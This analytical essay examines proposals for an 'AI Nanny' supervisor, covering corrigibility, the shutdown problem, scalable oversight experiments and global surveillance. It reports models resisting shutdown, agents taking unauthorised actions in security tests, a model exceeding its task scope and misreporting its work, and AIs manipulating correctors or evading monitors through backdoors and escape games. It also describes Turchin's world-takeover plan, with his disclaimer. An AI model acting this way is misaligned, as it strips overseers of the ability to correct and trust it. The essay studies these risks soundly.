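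One critic told Goertzel that an AI Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that improves itself and remains friendly. Goertzel found this "wholly implausible". He replied that preserving goals through radical self-modification raises thorny philosophical and technical problems, and that the uncertainty in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself is almost surely irreducible. An AI Nanny would avoid both difficulties by not modifying itself radically. It therefore could not become dramatically more intelligent, but Goertzel thought this tradeoff worthwhile for a limited period.

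A calculation supports him on the second of Muehlhauser and Salamon's difficulties, keeping goals stable. Suppose each redesign has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving an AI's goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals are still intact is about 99 percent after ten redesigns and about 37 percent after 1,000. A system that seldom redesigns itself can therefore tolerate an error rate that would be too high for a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

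However, the limit applies only to the AI Nanny's own general intelligence. An AI Nanny with robot factories would need programs to run its robots and search its surveillance records. If it writes those programs itself, its goals and restrictions have to carry over to them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) lists this as one requirement for a controllable AI, which should have an incentive to create further agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

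The limit also doesn't make the goals precise or preserve their meaning when the world changes. A supervisor has problems that a Friendly AI would not have in the same form. It has to enforce a line between dangerous and harmless technology while its intelligence is capped. A faster chip can help design both medicines and weapons. A paper that explains how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power doesn't describe a dangerous device, but it could undermine every rule based on computing power.

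Arbital, a website with articles on AI alignment, describes a technique for drawing such lines, called a conservative concept boundary. An AI that has seen many examples of burritos should make only things that closely resemble them. This is sensible when the AI is making the objects, because caution only makes the burritos less interesting. A supervisor, however, has to judge what other people make. It misses new dangers if it bans only what closely resembles known ones, but permitting only what closely resembles known safe technology blocks most invention, perhaps including the alignment research it was meant to allow time for. The people it supervises also have a reason to disguise their work.

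### Would a bounded task need less alignment?

Yudkowsky had earlier rejected limiting an AI's intelligence as a way to make it safe, but he later became interested in limiting its goals. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) discusses an AGI that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users. Bostrom calls this kind of AI a "genie". Unlike the Golem Genie, it takes one limited order at a time. The alternative is what Bostrom calls a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own.

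Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why an AGI built to carry out assigned tasks might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users about an ambiguous order before or during the work, and it needs only enough power for the task at hand. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing patients is difficult but may be simpler than explaining everything that people value. According to the article, these advantages would still only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The article also warns that users of a system that follows orders are tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it, whereas the makers of an autonomous Sovereign face that temptation mainly during development.

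The AI Nanny is a Sovereign that would step down on a set date. It would choose its own actions for up to two centuries, and would predict what people think instead of asking them. Describing its whole job as one task, such as "prevent unauthorised superintelligence until the year 2226", might make it a task-directed system. Whether it does depends on what makes a task bounded.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the enchanted broomstick from Disney's cartoon of the sorcerer's apprentice to show how a goal that seems limited can still lead to unlimited effort. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if a cauldron is at least 90 percent full before one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal is limited in space and time and has a maximum score. But the broomstick cannot be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its eyes or memory might be faulty. If one more bucket would raise its confidence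 from 99 to 99.9 percent, fetching it increases the expected score, and the same is true of the next bucket, so the broomstick continues until the workshop floods. The goal becomes bounded if the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success and then stops. It could still choose a plan that floods the workshop, so it also needs a limit on side effects.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to supervising the world. An AI Nanny could never be certain that no hidden laboratory exists, and each extra camera or inspection would slightly lower the chance of one. It would therefore also need a threshold at which to stop adding surveillance, which is hard to set for a long mandate. If a forbidden project has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one success in 200 years is about 18 percent. Keeping that 200-year chance below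 5 percent requires an annual chance below about one in 3,900.

No one can say in advance how much effort it will take to meet the threshold. Nobody is trying to drain the cauldron, but people may try to evade a supervisor, and evasion becomes easier as computing power gets cheaper. The supervisor must then work harder to keep the risk constant, so its task has no fixed limit on effort, even if it has an end date. The task also covers the whole planet, so in practice it does not qualify as bounded in either effort or space.

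Smaller jobs do qualify. "Check the registered data centres this month and report any run above the legal limit" is bounded in space, time and effort. Arbital's *Limited AGI* would also require every level of the AI's internal organisation to attempt only a bounded amount, because a subprogram for improving the accuracy of the reports "as far as possible" could always use more sensors. If that subprogram is limited too, people can assign such jobs one after another, decide what to do next after each report, and supervise a great deal without ever giving the system a mandate to rule.

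Consulting people takes a lot of human work. In a discussion attached to the article on task-directed AGI, a critic objects that consulting people about every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. If a worldwide supervisor referred only one person in a million to human officials each day, those officials would have about 8,000 cases a day to decide. The critic would instead have the AI predict most of the answers and consult people only occasionally, on the view that an AI that predicts well is about as safe as one that asks.

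A defender of task-directed AGI replies that asking about a burrito is much easier than predicting what people would think about its long-term effects on society, and thinks it more likely than not that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build. The critic seems right that an AI supervising the whole world would have to act faster than it could consult people. But an AI that predicts what the officials in charge would decide, and acts on those predictions, has taken over most of their job. Task-directed AGI is therefore useful for a supervisor with a few bounded duties, but not very useful for the supervisor Goertzel proposes.

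### Would the supervisor resist its makers?

Mistakes in an AI Nanny's goals would matter less if people could fix them later. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources gives a reason to expect this to be difficult, since an AI that is switched off cannot pursue its goal. In 2008 he called tendencies that are useful in this way "basic AI drives". He included the preservation of an AI's goals among them.

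Goertzel replied that an AI Nanny would have no equals to compete with, unless someone sneaked a comparable AI past its defences or it met alien minds. The first exception is the danger that the AI Nanny exists to prevent. The AI Nanny would have a reason to gather computers, robots and information before a rival appeared, since afterwards might be too late.

Contrary to Omohundro, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that AI does not value its own survival or growth at the expense of others, because it lacks the drive to maintain itself that makes living things value survival. That may be true of what an AI values for its own sake, but an AI Nanny would still protect itself in order to carry out its orders.

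*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the better objection that an agent may have many goals, and self-preservation can help with one while harming another. An AI that also cares about human preferences might accept shutdown when people want it. The AI Nanny has a goal of this kind, the inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose. If that goal outweighs the others and 80 percent of people want the AI Nanny off, it should not resist. So Omohundro's argument does not show that resistance is inevitable, because the outcome depends on how the AI Nanny's goals are weighted, which Goertzel never specified.

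Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, which gives an agent with such goals a reason to avoid causing one. An AI Nanny whose job includes ending disease and death, for example, would have a reason to avoid human extinction. But this reason does not help if the AI Nanny does not know that its plan will lead to disaster. If people noticed the flaw and tried to switch it off, the AI Nanny would see them as interfering with a good plan.

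### Correcting a supervisor

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as corrections, despite incentives to resist. Such a system should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' power to correct it as it develops. Nayebi (2026) explains that this aim is attractive because nobody has to specify all of human value first. Corrigibility would be the best answer to FAI-completeness for Goertzel's project, because people could launch an AI Nanny with imperfect goals and improve them over the years.

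Corrigibility is hard to reconcile with the maximising design that Goertzel describes. Thorstad presents an argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. If continuing to run is worth U by the agent's own goals, shutting down is worth P, and the probability of a press is p, the agent's expected value is pP + (1 − p)U. Whenever U is greater than P, the agent does better with a smaller p. For example, if U is 100, P is 20 and p is 50 percent, its expected value is 60. If it blocks the button so that p falls to 10 percent, its expected value rises to 92.

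Rewarding the agent for shutting down removes its reason to block or press the button only if the reward makes the two outcomes equally good. A bonus of 80 would do this at first. But if the agent finds a better plan and U rises to 110, it again has a reason to block the button, and if U falls to 90, it has a reason to press the button itself. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes this balance as nearly impossible to achieve. It suggests giving an AI duties that it may not trade off against other aims, but concedes that the AI would have a motive to find loopholes in them. The developers would still face the alignment problem, because they would need to specify the duties precisely and train the AI to follow them reliably.

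Nayebi had shown more generally, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), that no agent that maximises the total of a single stream of rewards can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward. An AI Nanny that combined its seven goals into a single reward would face this obstacle. One that put obedience to correction strictly above everything else might avoid it, but Goertzel's list contains no such goal.

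Another hope is that an AI could learn what people value and treat a shutdown command as evidence that it has made a mistake. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, such an AI may ignore the command if its designers have given it a wrong model of what people might value. Learning from people is also risky because, as *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) explains, an AI that accepts amendments to its instructions has an incentive to manipulate people into removing obstacles it faces. The AI Nanny must be open-minded toward suggestions from "intelligent, thoughtful humans", and it would have ample opportunity to influence those suggestions.

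A supervisory AI must also resist some people while obeying others, a difficulty that ordinary assistants mostly lack. Suppose five officials hold shutdown codes, and any three codes will turn the AI Nanny off. A group that wants to build a forbidden AI bribes three of them. If the AI Nanny obeys every valid set of codes, three bribes are enough to end supervision of the whole world. If it can reject codes it believes were obtained corruptly, it might also reject an honest correction, because a mistaken AI Nanny could easily conclude that someone has misled the officials. Requiring all five codes would make bribery harder, but it would also let a single official block a necessary shutdown.

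Goertzel's seven goals put much more weight on resisting modification than on accepting it. A corrigible supervisor would need the opposite balance, which would make it easier to capture.

Thorstad raises another problem, which he calls a safety tax. Existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem make an AI perform worse. A company might accept this in a consumer product, but an AI Nanny would have to adopt these solutions and still outperform every project that had not.

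### Do present systems keep to their mandate?

Goertzel divided the complaint that an AI Nanny is too hard to build into two parts, that AGI is hard and that "nannifying" an AGI is hard. His answer to the first has held up. It cited a survey from a 2009 conference, in which many AI researchers thought human-level AGI possible within a few decades. His answer to the second relied on designs with explicit goals, which the leading systems of 2026 lack.

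The shift to trained networks also weakens an assumption behind FAI-completeness. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an AI with a utility function (a formula that assigns a value to each state of affairs) and a genie that recognises only precise rules. A current language model has learned from human writing, and can usually tell that someone who asks it to end death does not want people persuaded to accept dying. It can also discuss whether a copied mind is a person. Stating goals in words the AI understands may therefore be less of an obstacle than it looked in 2012, but it remains uncertain whether the AI will act on what it understands.

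AI agents sometimes show poor judgement even on small tasks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent trying to protect someone's secret disabled its own mail server. It could have asked the person to change a password instead, and it failed to foresee that its owner would also lose the use of the server. An AI Nanny that protected secrets worldwide with as little sense of proportion would cause much more disruption.

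Tests of whether models allow themselves to be shut down have given mixed results. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided being shut down mid-task 88 to 95 percent of the time. When instructed to allow the shutdown, the two OpenAI models avoided it 2 percent of the time or less, but Grok 4 still did so 72 percent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models complied completely once they knew how to shut down or why they should. Thorstad concludes that results from one harmless task, with most of the resistance coming from one model, are poor evidence about catastrophes. He is right, and newer models have since replaced these. But the experiment does show that telling a model to allow shutdown did not always work.

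More recent evidence suggests that models do not always stay within the limits of an assignment. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times. In 10 runs, about 8 percent, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior".

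These figures don't estimate how often an AI supervisor would exceed its powers, because the institute chose permissive conditions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the agents had internet access and that some safeguards were switched off. The agents were also working on hacking problems, which invite aggressive methods. Lagonsin counts seven models, so five took no unauthorised action under the same conditions. It is unclear whether those five were better at keeping to the rules or merely less capable.

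The institute's simulated tests of OpenAI's models point toward the less encouraging explanation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. Astra may also have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, the most capable model in this series was the worst at respecting limits, and a supervisor has to be among the most capable systems in existence.

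In some of these runs, Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway because the action was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Astra understood the limit and exceeded it, whereas the Golem Genie obeys its instructions but misses their point. A more precise definition of "dangerous technology" would not stop a supervisor that correctly classified a laboratory as harmless from closing it for some reason of its own.

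OpenAI had a similar problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 it shelved the release planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

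GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by becoming less inclined to give up on hard tasks, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A supervisory AI would need both persistence and restraint to an unusual degree. It would have to persist against people who hide their work, and stop at the edge of its authority even when one more search would probably find something. If it made a million enforcement decisions a day and overstepped its authority in one of every 10,000, it would abuse its power 100 times a day.

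The inaccurate reports are at least as serious as the overstepping. Goertzel wants to learn how an AI Nanny behaves before trusting it with much power. That requires truthful information about its behaviour, and officials would need the same information to correct it later. OpenAI could withhold an unreliable model from the public, but once an AI Nanny controlled the world's surveillance and robots, withdrawing it would require its cooperation.

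## Could a weaker or narrower system supervise stronger ones?

If an AI Nanny would be too powerful to withdraw safely, a less capable supervisor could be an alternative, but it would still have to understand the projects it watches well enough to tell which ones are dangerous. A system clever enough to catch them all may itself be dangerous, so a safe supervisor may miss some. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) hope for a "Goldilocks' path" between the supervisor's ability to control research and people's ability to control the supervisor.

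Let C be the lowest capability at which a supervisor catches dangerous projects reliably enough, and D the highest at which people can still correct it or shut it down. A supervisor can meet both conditions only if C is lower than D, and nobody has measured either level. Alignment research raises D, but progress in AI raises C, because people running forbidden projects get better tools for hiding them. A supervisor that is good enough in one decade may therefore need an upgrade in the next, and the upgrade is safe only if alignment research has raised D far enough.

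### Supervising people and supervising rivals

Goertzel compared the AI Nanny to a person supervising chimps, which would place it well above C as long as it supervises unaided humans. But researchers, unlike chimps, may be able to build a system more intelligent than their supervisor. The AI Nanny would then be in the position of the chimps, and the comparison gives no reason to think it could contain that system.

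A supervisor can avoid a contest with a superintelligence by acting before the system is finished. Until then, the builders can only use the AI they already have to help hide the project. The supervisor therefore has to outmatch those tools, but it need not understand the system the builders hope to finish. A fairly simple program might detect that somebody has bought 100,000 specialised chips, even if it could not interpret the research.

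A supervisor can stop a dangerous project early only if the project already looks dangerous. Suppose the supervisor approves a training run because similar runs have been harmless, but the resulting model is far more capable than anyone expected. The supervisor then has to deal with a rival that already exists, even though nobody broke a rule. A weak supervisor would need a wide safety margin to guard against such surprises, so it would also block a lot of harmless work.

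### Turchin's narrow supervisor

In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, proposed supervising AI development without a superintelligence. He assumed that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe. Ordinary safety engineering would then rule out AGI, as it would a nuclear reactor with an unpredictable chain reaction. But a country that doesn't build AGI cannot stop others from building it, and Turchin thought that only powerful AI could watch every laboratory or prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics. He concluded that AGI "must exist and non-exist simultaneously". The phrase follows TRIZ, a method of solving engineering problems that starts by stating the contradiction in them.

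Turchin lists three ways in which an AI could fall short of fully existing:

- It could lack agency. A brain implant that extends a person's own thinking, for example, would have no separate goals to align.
- It could lack the artificial component, because its makers derived it from a human mind.
- It could lack general intelligence, and get its power from large amounts of data and other resources.

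The narrow AI Nanny belongs to the last kind. Removing general intelligence reduces the risk that the system will pursue its own goals, but it does not address the goals of the people who command it.

The plan has four steps. Somebody first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, and knows that they have it. They use it to take over the world, then set up a global surveillance system, the "AI Police", to control unauthorised AI research along with nuclear weapons and biological risks. Finally, they either ban advanced AI research or let it advance slowly along a safe path. Turchin thought an intelligence agency in the United States or China was most likely to gain this advantage, by combining narrow AI with the money, data and military power of a nuclear state.

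The first two steps are fragile by Turchin's own account. He expected the advantage to last no more than a year. Its holder might not recognise it, because rivals hide or exaggerate what they can do, so the holder would need extensive surveillance before the takeover as well as after it. He also conceded that most of what he described was a "major" advantage, Kaj Sotala's term for something much weaker than a decisive one. A smaller lead could make the attempt to use it more uncertain and more violent.

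Turchin wrote that the plan "is not what we recommend", only the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. He called it potentially dangerous and immoral because it means starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage. If one side overestimated its lead, it could cause a world war. Turchin and colleagues later added that a state might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike merely on learning that a rival intended to build an AI for this purpose. Yet *Narrow AI Nanny* ends by suggesting that the approach could be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence, which weakens the disclaimer.

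Turchin would have preferred countries to form a committee through the United Nations to prevent global risks, but he thought this unlikely without a shock such as a dangerous pandemic. A pandemic came within two years, but governments did not create a committee with the worldwide powers he had in mind. He also thought such a committee would need its own AI Police. If he was right, the case for narrow AI as an enforcer does not depend on anyone conquering the world. States could agree to install the AI Police, and the objections to a takeover would not apply.

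It is less clear that narrow AI could do the policing. Turchin wanted monitoring tools in every research centre capable of dangerous work, and compared them to "predictive policing" in New Orleans, where Palantir software identified potential criminals from their activity on social networks. Such software can draw on a long record of ordinary crimes, but there is no record of illegal superintelligence projects, so a narrow system would have to rely on its designers' guesses about what one would look like.

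Turchin also worried about a "blind spot" at the centre of the system, where the AI Police might watch everyone except the people running it. He suggested a decentralised arrangement in which everyone can see what everyone else is doing, but did not specify how it would work.

The plan's last step brings back the original dilemma. Turchin observed that a world government that refuses to build more advanced AI may fail to foresee new dangers, while one that builds it will face the control problem again. His supervisor would therefore only gain time. He also relied on narrow AI advancing while AGI lagged behind. That fit 2018 better than 2026, when the leading systems are general-purpose models. A government that wanted a supervisor made only of narrow AI would now have to forgo the most capable technology available, while forbidden projects could still use it.

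### A human mind as supervisor

Another of Turchin's proposals, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, uses an upload instead of an artificial mind. An upload is a working copy of a particular person's mind that runs on a computer. Turchin expects it to be less risky than other AI because it differs less from a human being. The upload would still act as the operating system for most of the world's computers and use that position for surveillance. Turchin and colleagues call such a supervisor an "AI king". It would get its extra intelligence by running faster than a biological brain, on all the hardware it could use.

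If the upload ran 100 times as fast as a person, it would experience 20,000 years during a 200-year mandate. Nobody knows whether a human character would survive that, or how ruling the world for so long would change it. Goertzel's reply that power corrupts people but not necessarily machines would not apply, because the upload has human psychology. The three authors accept that everything would depend on the ethics of the person copied, and that the idea is controversial technically, politically and morally.

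Speed also solves only part of the supervisor's problem. A fast upload could read every laboratory's records, which no human inspector could do. But if a design depends on ideas that no human could grasp in a lifetime, the upload might not understand it even with many lifetimes' worth of thinking time.

The technology is a further obstacle, since Turchin acknowledges that uploading is lagging. Research on uploading might well first produce AI that imitates the structure of the brain, which he regards as inherently dangerous. His more plausible substitutes are a functional model of a human mind and a group of people equipped with narrow AI. If the people in that group make the decisions, the group is a human agency with good tools, not a supervisory AI.

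### One supervisor or many

The upload and the narrow AI Nanny are two entries in a longer catalogue. Turchin and colleagues distinguish local solutions, which make one AI system safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They divide the global solutions into four classes:

- No AI: governments ban advanced AI, restrict something it requires, such as chip factories, or destroy the means of making it.
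- One AI: the first powerful AI, or one that many countries build together, prevents others from appearing. Goertzel's AI Nanny belongs here.
- A net of AIs: many systems watch and balance one another, so that together they can stop any one of them from taking over.
- Humans inside AI: people become part of the AI, through uploads, brain implants or organisations that combine human and machine work.

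All four approaches in the paper involve some kind of policing, and they differ more in who or what supervises AI than in whether it is supervised. According to the paper, only a powerful global government could enforce a ban, and the simplest of its four levels of AI Nanny is a surveillance network that would enforce a ban with little intelligence of its own. A system with humans inside it would need AI Police to prevent a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI emerges within the system and no longer needs the people.

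The net of AIs looks like the best way out of the dilemma, because no single member has to be intelligent enough to dominate the world. It protects people only while the members together are more capable than any rogue AI and willing to act against it. Like Goertzel's decentralised network, it might also be too slow to stop an engineered virus, as Turchin and colleagues admit. The members could also fail together if they are copies of one model, since extra copies add computing power but may all overlook the same trick.

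Another possibility is a large "data-driven" AI Nanny, built by an international project, that relies more on stored knowledge than on reasoning. The three authors expect it to be fairly safe because it would have difficulty improving its own opaque neural networks and would be too large to escape onto the internet. The first reason is less convincing now because, as Goertzel observed, coding agents built on opaque networks were helping to build their successors by 2026.

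"Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem" argued in 2019 that the world lacked the coordination to build an AI Nanny. It rejected the "no AI" class of solutions as unethical, because they give up the benefits of AI, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build it is intense. The approaches it favoured included the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for a collection of narrow AI services, none pursuing goals of its own, that could grow into AI Police. It also reported the main objection, from the writer Gwern, that a tool works more efficiently once somebody turns it into an agent. Companies have since turned language models into agents, so a supervisor made of tools would need a rule against such upgrades and someone to enforce it.

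### How oversight fails as the gap grows

None of these proposals estimates how large a capability gap a supervisor could tolerate. Research on scalable oversight, which studies how weaker overseers can supervise more capable AI, has begun to do so. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to thwart it. They rate both players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

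p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard's chance is 50 percent. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9 percent. At 800 points, the chance is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general capability. In Engels and colleagues' model, skill stays flat until a player is capable enough to play properly, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off when extra capability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. The slope of the linear part can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

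Suppose a Guard (the overseer) has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini (the evader), and each additional point of general capability is worth half a point to the Houdini in the game. A Houdini with 400 more points of general capability gains 200 in the game, which cancels the Guard's advantage, and the Guard wins half the time. If each additional point is instead worth a full point in the game, the Guard ends up 200 behind and wins about 24 percent of the time. Designers should therefore look for jobs in which the overseer starts with an advantage and extra capability helps the overseer more than the evader.

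Developers could also use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point Elo advantage over an equally capable system, and each extra point of general capability adds one point to either side's score in the oversight contest. If the final system is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer, direct oversight succeeds about 1 percent of the time. With six steps of 200 points, each step succeeds about 76 percent of the time and the whole chain about 19 percent. But a chain makes success less likely if the overseer has no initial advantage, and splitting a 400-point gap into two steps then lowers the chance from about 9 percent to 6 percent.

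Engels and colleagues fitted their model to four games between language models and estimated the chance of success for a gap of 400 points in general capability, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the Houdini does | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Poses as a villager while secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues to win over a judge, whatever the truth | 51.7% |
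| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful function in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate who guesses is right half the time, so the result for that game is much less encouraging than it looks. In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally declines as the capability gap grows.

The reasons differ by game. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the Guard. In Wargames, greater capability helped the Guard a good deal but the escaping AI only a little. These results suggest that a better-designed task could help a weak supervisor considerably.

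A supervisor with a long mandate would need a much lower failure rate than any of these because, as Engels and colleagues point out, the risk of permanently losing control accumulates with every contest. If it faced one new generation of AI a year, it would have to fail less than about 0.35 percent of the time to have an even chance of lasting Goertzel's 200 years.

The percentages for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, which assume that the fitted lines continue straight beyond the data. Engels and colleagues measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. The models they list were rated from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no Houdini in the experiments was 400 points above its Guard.

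The games also do not closely resemble the supervision of real laboratories. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a third model narrated the attempted escape and decided whether it had succeeded. A model that can describe a clever escape may be unable to carry one out, while a system trained to deceive over a long period might do better than one playing a part. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks, which can span many files. The Guards did not have to detect that a contest was under way, whereas a supervisor would first have to find the hidden project.

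A real supervisor would have some advantages over a villager in Mafia, who can only talk and vote. It could search buildings, test copies of a suspicious model many times, or cut off the power without proving that anyone had done wrong. The games therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well a supervisor would do. Their most useful lesson is that a weaker system's ability to supervise a stronger one depends heavily on the task.

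### Helping a weak overseer

In 2026, researchers looked for ways to improve weak overseers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared judges that heard only the proposer's defence with judges that also heard a critic, which was free to agree or disagree.

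Adding the critic improved judges' scores in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In those three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is the improvement a supervisor most needs, because accepting a wrong solution corresponds to approving a dangerous project. A single opening criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so the method need not use much compute.

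The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It had no clear advantage over the judges at recognising errors, and they took its objections as evidence in themselves and did less checking of their own. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked its claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers say. But if the pattern holds, officials could use a strong AI to find problems without fully trusting it, provided they could verify the problems themselves.

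Humans may gain more from AI debate than weaker AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. Each question had only two possible answers, and people were still wrong more than four times in ten after the debate.

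The AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though this could have been due to chance. The AI judges had less room to improve because they started much higher than the humans. Still, the results count against replacing human officials with a weak AI merely because it can process more cases.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When judges who were all alike discussed a question, a minority that began with the right answer often gave it up, and one that began with the wrong answer was less likely to be corrected. The effect reversed in diverse panels. AI Police made up of many copies of one model could therefore abandon a correct warning after discussing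 it.

In another method, the AI systems try to resolve their differences instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that stepwise resolution beat debate by 6.3 percent on average for the weakest judge, but did 2.8 and 3.7 percent worse for stronger ones. These results come from a single pair of advising models. Cooperation also removes a safeguard, because two deceptive systems could agree on a false account to give the supervisor. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters, too, might collude against the judge.

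Narrow supervisors do best when someone can state exactly what to check. *FormalJudge* (2026) compared AI judges with formal verification, which tests mechanically whether specified conditions hold. The experiment paired judges and agents of four sizes from one model family, and some of the agents' records contained deception. The AI judges were less accurate on larger agents, because these produced more convincing fake files and false reasoning. Formal verification outperformed the best AI judge, and its lead widened as the agents got larger.

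*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which nine language models acting as safety monitors fell an average of 39 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy, even when the evidence was clearest. A program of about 20 lines achieved the best possible accuracy. More capable models showed no detectable advantage, although a sample of nine would reveal only a large one. When the researchers told the models what to compare, their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, so they had been capable of the task but had not worked out which comparison mattered.

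These results support using a narrow supervisor for well-defined duties. A simple program could check whether a declared training run has used more computing power than its licence permits. A superintelligent applicant could not persuade the program to change its result, but could feed it false measurements. Nobody can write a similar check for whether a research idea will lead to a dangerous AI, or whether a new model is safe to release. Those questions have no set of known correct answers to test a supervisor against, so its builders could not measure how often it was wrong.

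## How would a supervisor detect forbidden AI development?

A program that checks declared training runs against their licences cannot detect undeclared ones. The supervisor first has to find the project, and Goertzel's third premise is that people are losing the ability to do so. When critics objected that worldwide surveillance was too hard to build, Goertzel replied that surveillance technology was advancing quickly for more ordinary reasons. He cited *The Transparent Society*, where David Brin argues that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing.

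If Brin is right, people will have plenty of information but too little time to interpret it. Even if one person could follow 100 camera feeds at once, watching eight billion people would take 80 million observers on every shift. That is a good reason to use software, but software that sorts video need not be more intelligent than people or command any robots. The premise therefore supports automated monitoring much better than it supports an AI Nanny.

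### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why preventing a single catastrophic act might require watching everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably cooperate to solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a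 fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would rediscover it. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal either. Punishment would not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because for some technologies a handful of attackers, or even one, would be enough. That leaves intercepting each attacker during the preparations, and the authorities would have to watch everyone because nobody knows in advance who the attackers are.

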